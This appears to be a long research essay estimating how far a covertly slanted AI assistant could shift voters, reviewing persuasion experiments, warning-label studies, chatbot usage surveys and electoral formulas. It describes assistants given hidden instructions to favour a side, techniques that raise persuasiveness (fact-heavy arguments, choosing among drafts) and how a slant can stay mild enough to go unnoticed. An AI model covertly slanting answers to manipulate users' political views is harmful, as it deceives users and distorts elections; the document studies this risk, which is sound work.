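The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment probably failed because it described bias as something that remains despite developers' efforts and called AI systems "helpful tools". Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility that someone was using the chatbot to manipulate people. Suspicion about motives seems to protect people better than a reminder that AI can be wrong.

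Warnings may also work only when people want to resist the chatbot's influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Labels saying the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust in it. But the labels barely changed how convinced people were that they were right, and didn't make them more willing to repair the relationship. In the two political experiments, by contrast, the chatbot argued against what most participants believed, so they had a view to defend.

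These findings are compatible with the results of the search experiments because noticing a slant is different from being warned about one. Researchers can assign warnings at random, but participants who notice a slant on their own may already differ from the rest, for instance by reading more carefully.

Suppose that 50 careful readers would each move 20 points if they did not notice the slant, and 50 people who skim would each move 5. Half of the careful readers notice the slant, which reduces their shift to 15 points. None of the skimmers notice, so the 75 people who miss the slant move 10 points on average. Noticing reduces the shift by a quarter for everyone who notices, but comparing the two groups makes it appear to increase the shift.

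In the 2017 search experiment, which used random assignment, a warning banner cut vote manipulation power by 43%, close to the reduction from warnings about assistants.

Some people may still shift further toward the favored side because they notice a slant, as Epstein and Robertson suggested, especially if they have no opinion to defend. The same could happen with an assistant when the subject is unfamiliar, so the results of the warning experiments may not fully apply to obscure contests.

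An operator who slants answers covertly will not warn users, so the forecast should not be reduced by 28% or 48%. Some users suspect bias without a warning. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Press coverage of an assistant's slant could have a similar effect to a warning. Openness would have other disadvantages for an operator. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain about hypothetical campaign contacts. Respondents found openly persuasive contact less acceptable than informational contact, and contact from an AI less acceptable than contact from a person. The study did not measure whether any of these contacts would change people's minds.

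### A forecast that experiments can test

The forecast is for the average shift towards the favoured side, on a 100-point scale, immediately after one conversation with several answers. It compares a slanted assistant with a balanced one, among people with no firm opinion who have received no warning. A strong slant means nearly all the material supports one side. A mild slant means both sides appear, but one gets more space or better arguments.

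All the figures come from the search and feed experiments. The forecast doesn't use how far assistants moved people in the warning experiments, because that kind of evidence is supposed to test it. To convert standardised effects into points, the forecast assumes a standard deviation of about 30 points, roughly what the results from Xu and colleagues imply.

Compared with search, a conversation's one-sided writing, absence of competing results, hidden sources and tailoring to the user should strengthen the effect of a slant, while sycophancy and factual questions should weaken it. The sizes of most of these influences have not been measured. Because there is no good way to calculate their net effect, the forecast keeps its central estimates close to the findings from search and feed studies and gives wide ranges around them.

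In the forecast, mild slant has a quarter of the effect of strong slant. In exploratory results from Draws and colleagues, the gap between opposite rankings was about a quarter as large under moderate slant as under extreme slant. This is weak evidence, but few other experiments directly compare two strengths of slant.

| Matter and slant | Expected shift, points out of 100 | Plausible range | Reason |
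|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, strong | 15 | 10–20 | Sorted rankings and videos about unknown candidates moved people 15 to 20 points. Rankings on less familiar issues moved them about 10. |
| Unfamiliar, mild | 4 | 2–9 | A quarter of the strong effect. The upper end is the effect of one slanted text above balanced results. |
| Familiar, strong | 3 | 1–6 | The Indian rankings had an effect of about 3 points. Slanted videos on familiar issues had mostly no effect, and at most 5 points. |
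| Familiar, mild | 1 | 0–2 | A quarter of the strong effect. X's mild slant moved opinions by about 4 points, but over seven weeks. |

The search and feed evidence underestimates the influence of conversation if strongly slanted assistants move opinions about well-known candidates by much more than 6 points, and overestimates it if they move opinions on unfamiliar matters by much less than 10 points. For unfamiliar matters, effects that last until election day should be roughly half the size of the initial ones, as in the earlier estimate for obscure contests. The figures for familiar matters should shrink less, because they are already close to what the field experiments found.

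## Testing the forecast on AI assistants

The forecast is that one conversation with a strongly slanted assistant will move people without firm opinions by about 15 points out of 100 on unfamiliar matters and 3 points on familiar ones. These figures can be tested against several experiments in which researchers instructed assistants to favour one side, had people use them, and then measured those people's opinions.

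Many of these experiments compare people who talked to assistants arguing for opposite sides. As with the search rankings, half the gap between the two groups is the best estimate of the effect of slanting an assistant toward one side.

### Assistants that openly argue for a candidate

A covert slant has to stay mild enough to go unnoticed, but an assistant that persuades openly doesn't have this limit. The effect of open persuasion is therefore a rough upper bound on the effect of covert slant. Covert slant could still exceed it, because people who expect persuasion may resist it, as the warning experiments showed.

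*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in December 2025, reports experiments from three national elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with an assistant that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They marked their preference before and after the chat on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the study.

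After the conversation, the two groups were 2.9 points apart (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7), so each assistant moved people by about 1.4 points. The gap was about 3.8 points when the assistant discussed policies and 2.0 when it discussed the candidates' personalities.

Press accounts give larger figures because they focus on people who initially favoured the other candidate. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris assistant moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump assistant moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports a larger shift among Harris voters, at almost 4 points, than among Trump voters, at about 2.3. The paper's supplement fits Waldron's account better. The gap between the two assistants was about 3.7 points among people who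 leaned towards Trump and 2.1 among people who leaned towards Harris, although the difference between these two gaps is only just statistically significant.

Few Americans changed their vote. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the pro-Harris assistant, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Some of the increase probably came from supporters who became more willing to vote. In the answer-box experiment, by contrast, the shift in votes was more than twice the shift on the preference scale, probably because many participants had no real preference between two Australian politicians.

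The effects were larger in Canada, where 1,530 people discussed Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where 2,118 discussed Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Waldron describes opposition voters there as moving by about 10 points, but in the supplement that figure is the gap between people who talked to assistants supporting opposing candidates. People moved 4.6 to 5.2 points from where they started. In Canada, intended votes rose by 5.0 percentage points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

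Much of the effect depended on statements presented as facts. When Lin and colleagues told the assistants to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Under that instruction, the pro-Nawrocki assistant moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

Lin and colleagues also tested a less familiar issue, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against it. That is about 11 points for each side, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 14. Even the 99 strong opponents became 15 points more favourable than a control group. The same participants hardly changed their views on legalising cannabis, so the assistant had not simply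 made them more relaxed about drugs in general.

### Arguments about policy issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the last experiment, the four most advanced models shifted participants' agreement by 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100 compared with a control group.

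Some participants in the study only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. A conversation with the same model was 41% or 52% more persuasive, depending on the model. The effect was about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. The experiments with slanted summaries, snippets and answer boxes found similar effects to the message, of 7 to 9 points. A one-sided text alone therefore has most of the effect of a conversation.

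Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. This may not conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' result, because a 3-point advantage is easy to miss in a smaller study. The two studies largely agree on tailoring. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave some assistants information about the user, such as age, party and earlier answers, persuasion rose by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. Tailoring was one reason to expect more influence from conversation than from search, but it matters very little.

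The choice of instructions and training made a bigger difference:

| Change to the assistant | Effect on persuasion, points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | +1.6 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Choosing each reply from at least 12 drafts with a model that predicts persuasion, open models | +2.3 |
| The same method, models that companies had already post-trained | +0.6 |
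| Information about the user | +0.4 |

Choosing among drafts raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, so an operator would not need the largest model. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that combining all the methods gave an estimated effect of 16 points on average, and 26 among people who initially disagreed.

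Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. This figure comes from comparing eight styles of persuasion that also differed in other ways, so adding 20 claims would not necessarily add 6 points. The methods that made assistants more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An operator who tries to maximize persuasion therefore risks errors that a journalist or rival could catch.

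Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 Americans. In their first experiment, in August 2025, assistants argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

| Source of the argument | Tuition, percentage points | Minimum wage, percentage points |
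|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Video of a human advocate | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The minimum-wage video failed to play, so its figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models that are now about a year old (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4). Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

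These percentages look much larger than the British results because the studies used different measures. Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported the assistant's side at all, so someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement was treated as fully converted. If opinion was about evenly split, the effects equal roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

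Chen and colleagues did not find that instructing models to use facts made them more persuasive overall. In the first experiment, the instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and slightly increased the effects of the other three models. This is compatible with the results from Canada and Poland. Removing facts clearly makes an assistant less persuasive, but asking for more facts may not help a model that already uses many.

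The largest shift comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic beliefs, where agreement fell by the equivalent of 30 points out of 100 among participants who received no warning. Several features of the study inflate this number. Everyone started out holding the belief, so random changes could only lower agreement, and there was no control group without a persuasive conversation. According to the published version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, anyone who switched to the economists' view, however hesitantly, was also counted as having dropped the belief completely. The assistant also had expert consensus on its side, which an operator promoting a candidate would usually lack.

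### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the US election experiment at about a third.

Lin and colleagues measured persistence by how well each person's immediate change predicted the change that remained more than a month later. The result would be 1 if the whole change lasted and 0 if none of it did. This method detects persistence more reliably than comparing the groups again, because small effects become hard to see once they shrink. But it also includes changes that the assistant didn't cause, such as when someone marked the scale carelessly the first time.

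Competing information may erode the effect less than expected. Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence that the shift in candidate preference faded faster among people who followed election news closely, or that it faded less among people who could recall something about the conversation.

The forecast assumed that about half of the effect on unfamiliar issues would last until election day. For a conversation a month before the vote, 40% now looks like a better estimate. None of these experiments measured how long the effects of covert slant last, so the estimate assumes that the effects of covert and open persuasion fade at the same rate.

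### Slant that users did not know about

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, an assistant with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told them beforehand that the assistant might be biased.

In the first task, participants learned about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage) and the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law on the wildlife trade). They used the assistant much like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the assistant's opinion.

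Five of the eight comparisons with the neutral assistant showed a significant shift towards the assistant's side. The other three showed shifts close to zero, in cases where people already agreed with the assistant or the neutral version had moved them the same way. The average effect across all eight was about 0.4 standard deviations, or very roughly 10 points out of 100. Participants were influenced even though most of them had only asked for information.

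In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Democrats with a conservative assistant moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans with a liberal assistant moved about 8% in the opposite direction. Both figures measure change from each person's first proposal without subtracting the change in the neutral group, so some of the movement may have happened anyway.

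The slanted assistants used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different aspects of the subject. For example, the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A covert operator would do something similar, because choosing which aspects to discuss requires no false statements.

But when Fisher and colleagues asked afterwards, 54% of the people with a slanted assistant thought it was probably or definitely biased. Those who noticed the bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The search experiments also suggested that noticing a slant doesn't reliably protect people from it.

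A slanted assistant can also influence people while helping them write. Fisher and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and co-authors in which people wrote a short essay on a familiar subject, whether social media is good for society. An autocomplete tool suggested text that favoured one side, and participants' expressed views shifted by about half a standard deviation, or around 15 points out of 100, compared with a control group. Fisher and colleagues also note that other studies of autocomplete found no influence, so this result should carry little weight in a forecast about answers to political questions.

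### How far unsteered assistants lean

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, first measured the political positions of 43 models and then tested whether those positions influence people. They measured the positions by asking the models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a large survey of American voters. This let them place the models on the same scales as politicians, judges and voters.

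Most models looked moderate next to members of Congress on the main party divide, but every model was on the Democratic side when compared with ordinary voters. Large differences between issues are also lost in an overall score. Mistral Large, for instance, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. About half of all the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

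The researchers also compared three models before and after instruction tuning. All three started fairly near the political centre and moved towards the position of strong Democrats. This supports Bladon and Bent's finding that post-training creates or strengthens much of a model's political lean.

Forced answers to survey questions may say little about ordinary conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore took about a thousand real political conversations with ChatGPT and gave the users' opening questions to five other models. Three AI judges classified the answers:

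| Model | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers | 12.8% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% |

All the models leaned liberal overall, but most of their answers were neutral. The judges often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The judges also compared different models' answers to the same question, so they could not detect a slant that shows only in how one model treats different parties.

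### The experiment with steered and unsteered assistants

Aldahoul and colleagues then asked each of 1,523 Americans to choose "support" or "oppose" for proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On each topic, participants either answered immediately or first talked with an assistant for three minutes. They did not know which model they had or whether it was meant to favour a side.

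The researchers used the models with the most liberal and most conservative measured positions on each topic. Some had a gentle hidden instruction to argue their side, and the others only had to stay on topic and behave naturally.

| Comparison | Difference in support, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All assistants together | 3.5 |
| Unsteered assistants | −0.2 |
| Steered compared with unsteered | 10.6 |

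The 3.5-point figure is an average of steered conversations, which had a clear effect, and unsteered ones, which had none. It depends on the mix of the two, so it is not a good estimate of what an ordinary assistant does.

The 10.6 points measure the gap between assistants arguing opposite sides, so each side accounts for about 5. The paper's odds ratios suggest a larger effect. An assistant steered to be conservative multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, which would take an evenly split group to 68% conservative. These ratios compare people who are alike in party, age and other traits, which makes an effect look larger than it is across a whole sample, but that may not explain the entire discrepancy. The effect of one steered assistant is between 3 and 10 points on a 100-point scale, depending on which figures one converts.

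This is a considerable effect for such light steering. By the researchers' own check, 60% of the steered conversations ended on the assistant's assigned side, compared with 50% of the unsteered ones. The main results also include 391 conversations in which the participant wrote nothing before the timer ran out.

The same check changes how to interpret the result for unsteered assistants. If only half of their conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the survey questions, the models' measured positions hardly showed in what they told people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that those positions do not carry over into short conversations about specific proposals, but much weaker evidence that a mild slant has no effect when it does appear.

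Aldahoul and colleagues set a useful limit on the influence of unsteered assistants. Their confidence interval excludes an effect of more than about 2 percentage points for each side in an evenly split group. This seems to contradict a study by Potter and co-authors, which Phan and colleagues cite as showing that leading models often move users' opinions towards particular positions. Differences in models or subjects may explain the disagreement, and the null result applies only to four policy topics and a three-minute conversation.

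### Comparing the forecast with the results

The forecast passes both tests, one on well-known candidates and one on unfamiliar topics. But it clearly underestimates the effect on familiar policy issues, which neither test covered.

All figures in the table are points out of 100 for one side, immediately after a conversation. The revised figures separate familiar candidates from familiar policies.

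| Matter and slant | Forecast and range | Experimental results | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, strong | 15 (10–20) | 11 for the psychedelics measure, roughly 10 for obscure policies | 11 (8–15) |
| Unfamiliar, mild | 4 (2–9) | None | 3 (1–8) |
| Well-known candidates, strong | 3 (1–6) | 1.4 in the United States, 5 in Canada and Poland | 3 (1–6) |
| Familiar policies, strong | 3 (1–6) | 9–12 on British issues, about 9–14 on tuition and the minimum wage, 3–10 on four US topics | 9 (4–14) |
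| Well-known candidates, mild | 1 (0–2) | None | 1 (0–2) |
| Familiar policies, mild | 1 (0–2) | About 0 for unsteered assistants, whose slant barely showed | 2 (0–5) |

The revised figures for mild slant still depend on the assumption that mild slant has a quarter of the effect of strong slant. No experiment on assistants has tested that ratio.

Familiarity explains well why assistants sway voters less on candidates than on obscure ballot measures. In Lin and colleagues' study, one assistant moved Americans about 11 points on psychedelics and 1.4 points on the presidential race. In the search experiments, the effect was similarly smaller for the Indian election than for the Australian candidates.

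Familiarity doesn't explain the differences between countries as well. Canadians and Poles were choosing their own leaders in the middle of a campaign, yet their preferences shifted more than three times as much as Americans' did. Perhaps they knew some of the candidates less well, since Carney had entered electoral politics only months earlier and Trump was running for the third time. But the bigger reason is probably that Americans' preferences were more fixed. The statistical model that predicted people's final preference mainly from their initial one explained 94% of the variation in the United States and 79% in Canada and Poland.

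The same distinction applies to policies. Most Americans have heard of the minimum wage, but many have probably never thought hard about how it affects employment, and few belong to a party mainly because of it. A new argument can therefore change their opinion of it more easily than it can change their vote for president. This fits Kulane's finding that people with weak attitudes are much more likely to change them after a search.

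General political knowledge does not seem to protect people the way a firm opinion does. Aldahoul and colleagues found that persuasion did not reliably differ with how much news people followed or how interested they were in politics. They found that people were persuaded less when an assistant argued against their own party, but this result needs replication because a pilot study had suggested the opposite.

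The forecast was also low because it relied on experiments that used weak treatments and dealt with familiar policies. Liu and colleagues changed which videos people could choose, and the experiment on X slightly changed the mix of posts, whereas a steered assistant presents several minutes of argument for one side. The single-text experiments on subjects such as school uniforms and fluoridation were a better guide, since they found effects of 7 to 9 points and conversation increases the effect by about half.

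These averages cover everyone in each sample, while the forecast is for people without firm opinions, so undecided voters may move more than 1.4 points in a US presidential race. But the effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the assistants in most of these experiments argued as persuasively as they could, and participants had agreed to a conversation about politics.

### The missing experiment

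None of these experiments tests the slant a careful operator would be most likely to use. Such an operator's assistant would answer ordinary questions over several weeks, slightly favouring one side and sometimes including a point for the other. Users would bring up politics only when they wanted to.

The effect of such a slant could be smaller or larger than that of a single conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade, but point out that people return to the same assistant, which could renew a small shift or add to it. Users might also tire of the same arguments or notice the pattern. Forecasters therefore cannot simply multiply the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

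Researchers could test this by giving volunteers free access to an assistant during a campaign. One group would get a version that mildly favours Reed, another a version that mildly favours Cole, and a third a balanced one. They would ask the volunteers their opinions beforehand, on election day and a month later, and record which conversations mentioned the race. They would also need a strongly slanted version to find out whether mild slant has a quarter of the effect of strong slant.

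The experiment would need to be large but not impossibly so. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups, each needs about

n = 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²

people. Suppose the two slants each move opinion by 1 point, which makes a gap of 2. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and people's initial opinions explain 79% of the variation, as in Canada, the remaining standard deviation is about 14. Each group then needs 16 × (14 / 2)², or nearly 800 people, who actually discuss politics with the assistant. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, about 32% of chatbot users had done so in the previous four weeks, so the researchers would have to recruit about 2,500 people per group. They would need more in practice, because opinions also change for other reasons over several weeks.

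Such an experiment would have to hide the slant from people who are about to vote. Fisher and colleagues also hid their slant, but they chose fairly neutral topics and told participants about the slant immediately afterwards. Lin and colleagues used real elections, but randomised the direction of persuasion so that the study would not favour one candidate overall. A study of covert slant could assign equal numbers of participants to each side and tell everyone about the slant before election day, but it could not then measure the effect on actual votes.

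## Estimating the effect on an electorate

The experiments measure how much a slanted assistant changes its users' views. To estimate the effect on an election, a forecaster also needs to know how many voters would use that assistant, how much of the effect would remain on election day, and how many votes that remaining effect would change.

### The 2015 formula

In 2015, Epstein and Robertson proposed a short formula for the largest winning margin that slanted search results could overturn:

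W = i × u × VMP

Here, i is the share of voters who are online, u is the share of online voters who are undecided, and VMP (vote manipulation power) is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate.

Suppose a town has 100,000 voters, of whom 80% are online, and 10% of those are undecided. That makes 8,000 persuadable people, and suppose they are evenly split between Reed and Cole. If slanted results have a VMP of 25%, Reed's supporters in this group rise from 4,000 to 5,000 and Cole's fall to 3,000. Reed gains a lead of 2,000 votes, which is 2% of the town:

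0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02

Reed's share of the vote rises by only 1 percentage point, half the change in the margin.

This estimate is close to a best case for the manipulator. It assumes that every undecided voter who is online sees the slanted results, remembers them until election day, hears nothing persuasive from Cole, and votes the way they said they would when asked minutes after searching. But the formula leaves out decided voters, a few of whom might also be swayed.

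The estimate depends heavily on which VMP is used. In the Indian experiment, where people knew the candidates, the favoured candidate gained 3.6 percentage points. At that rate, the same 8,000 people would give Reed 288 extra votes and a lead of at most 576, or about 0.6% of the town.

The same arithmetic is a useful check on Epstein's claim that Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 US presidential election. In the US ranking experiment, the favoured candidate gained 18.6 points. At that rate, persuading 25.5 million people would require 137 million undecided voters who all saw slanted results, and only about 155 million people voted. If the claim refers to the margin between candidates, it would require 69 million. The lower figure would require 17 to 34 million undecided voters, all of them exposed.

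### How many people ask assistants about elections

An estimate for assistants should start with the share of voters who ask them about elections, rather than the share who are online, because most people who use an assistant don't ask it about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get election information shortly before the 2026 midterms. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October.

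Other surveys give higher figures, largely because they ask different questions. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites another survey in which 40% of adults had used AI for election-related information. In Britain, about one in eight voters consulted chatbots around the 2024 general election, according to the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*

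The Pew figure is the best one for forecasting a particular election because it measures what people were doing at the time. It may understate chatbot use among voters, since many adults skip midterm elections and those who research candidates are probably less likely to. But young people vote less, and Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

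Undecided voters seem to use assistants less than other voters do. In the May poll, 9% of people who were undecided about the congressional elections expected to consult a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. Undecided voters were also less likely to use the other sources in the poll, so the few who do ask an assistant may get little information from anywhere else.

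Most of the 8% of U.S. adults who used AI chatbots for election information wanted facts. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which is only about 3% of all adults.

Some of these people knew almost nothing about the contests they were asking about. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they relied on chatbots for lower offices with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed the ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined. ChatGPT seems similarly reluctant, since the Algorithms+Elections Project found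 an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice during the midterms. An operator who made an assistant openly recommend candidates would therefore be easy to notice.

The market is also concentrated. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults, or nearly nine in ten chatbot users. Gemini reaches about half of those users, and Grok and Claude at most about a fifth each. These shares add up to more than 100% because many people use several assistants.

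Far more people see AI-written summaries in search results. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults read them, and 62% of voters in the May poll expected to use Google to learn about candidates. Aral and colleagues got a summary for 67% of their test queries in the United States. If these three figures are independent and apply to political searches, about 25% of voters would read an AI summary about the candidates (0.62 × 0.60 × 0.67).

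### A fuller estimate

A better formula for assistants multiplies four inputs:

average shift = share who consult an assistant on the matter × share of those who use the slanted one × average effect per exposed user × persistence

The result is the average shift in opinion across the whole electorate, on a 100-point scale. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains when people vote, which is about 40% for a conversation a month before the vote.

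A cautious case is a national race between well-known candidates in which one company slants an assistant used by half of all chatbot users. An effect of 2 points lies between the forecasts for mild and strong slant. With the British usage figure from 2024, the average shift is

0.125 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.05 points.

With Pew's figure of 8% for the 2026 midterms, it falls to 0.03 points.

The table compares this with three other cases. The effects of 11 points come from the forecast for strong slant on an unfamiliar matter.

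| Case | Consult AI on the matter | Of those, use the slanted system | Effect per user, points | Persistence | Average shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National race, assistant with half of users | 8% | 50% | 2 | 40% | 0.03 |
| National race, Google's AI summaries | 25% | 100% | 2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Local race, most-used assistant, consulted while voting | 3% | 90% | 11 | 100% | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar ballot measure, very high use | 40% | 90% | 11 | 40% | 1.6 |

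In the local race, persistence is full because people who ask for help while filling out their ballots have no time to forget the answer. The reach is the 3% of adults who wanted help choosing, although not all of them would have asked about the same race.

The last case is an upper limit for present use rather than a prediction, because it assumes that everyone who has used AI for any election information asked about one obscure measure and received a strongly one-sided answer.

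Google's summaries have a larger estimated effect than the assistant in the first case because they reach many more people. The estimate for the summaries is rougher, since nobody seems to have tested slanted summaries about well-known candidates. It uses the 2 points from the forecast for conversations, which tend to persuade more than a single text.

All four estimates may be somewhat high because the effects per user are forecasts for people without firm opinions, but many people who consult an assistant have already decided.

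### From opinions to votes

A shift of 1 point on an opinion scale does not necessarily change the vote by 1 percentage point, because only people who cross the midpoint change sides. On a scale from 0 (Cole) to 100 (Reed), the number who cross depends on how many were close to 50:

change in vote share ≈ shift in points × percentage of voters at each point near the middle

If voters are spread evenly along the scale, each point holds 1% of them, so a shift of 2 points raises Reed's share by 2 percentage points. In a polarised race with only 10% of voters between 40 and 60, each point in that range holds 0.5%, and the same shift adds 1 percentage point. If 60% of voters are in that range, as they might be for an obscure local office, it adds 6. Voters are unlikely to all move equally far, as this calculation assumes, but it shows why the same persuasion can produce very different numbers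 of votes.

Forecasters can also estimate the effect from flip rates. Researchers ask people before and after a conversation how they would vote, then count the switches in each direction. If 30 of 1,000 users switch from Cole to Reed and 10 switch from Reed to Cole, Reed's net gain is 20 people, or 2%. A forecaster can subtract any net change in a control group and use the result in place of the effect on the scale. The total number of switches would be misleading because people also change their answers at random.

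For well-known candidates, the two routes give similar results. Lin and colleagues' assistants moved Americans about 1.4 points on the scale, and the share intending to vote for the favoured candidate rose by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. In Canada, opinion shifted by about 5 points and the share rose by 5.0 and 7.2 percentage points. Multiplying the opinion shift by 1 to 1.5 therefore seems reasonable for national races. Some of these gains came from supporters who became more willing to vote, each of whom adds one vote to the margin, whereas a voter who switches sides changes it by two.

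For unfamiliar contests, votes can move much more than opinions. The answer box about Australian candidates moved opinions 9 points on the scale, but the favoured candidate gained about 19 percentage points of the vote. At the same ratio, the 1.6-point shift on the ballot measure might mean a change of more than 3 percentage points in the vote. Unlike real voters, however, participants in that experiment could not leave an obscure question blank.

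In the cautious national case, Reed's share would rise by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points and the margin by up to 0.1. The example for the 2015 formula gave a margin at least 20 times as large. An effect this small would still matter in an extremely close race. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, and changing the margin by 0.06 points would have shifted it by about 3,600 votes.

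### What it costs to reach voters

A campaign that builds its own persuasive chatbot has to get voters to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what this would cost, using two experiments with 10,417 participants and a trial of online advertising.

In the first experiment, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to public benefits by 0.36 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points out of 100, and the video raised it by 0.35. Whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human made no detectable difference. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real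 campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements were about as persuasive as the chatbot, and slightly more so on one measure.

Newer models may have an advantage over human advocates that these models lacked. In the later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, assistants persuaded more people than a video of a human advocate did.

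Support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after either treatment in the first experiment, and by about 5 points at the follow-up five weeks later. Chen and colleagues used the 5 points to calculate the cost of each persuaded voter:

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
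| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Same, with a $1 reward for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

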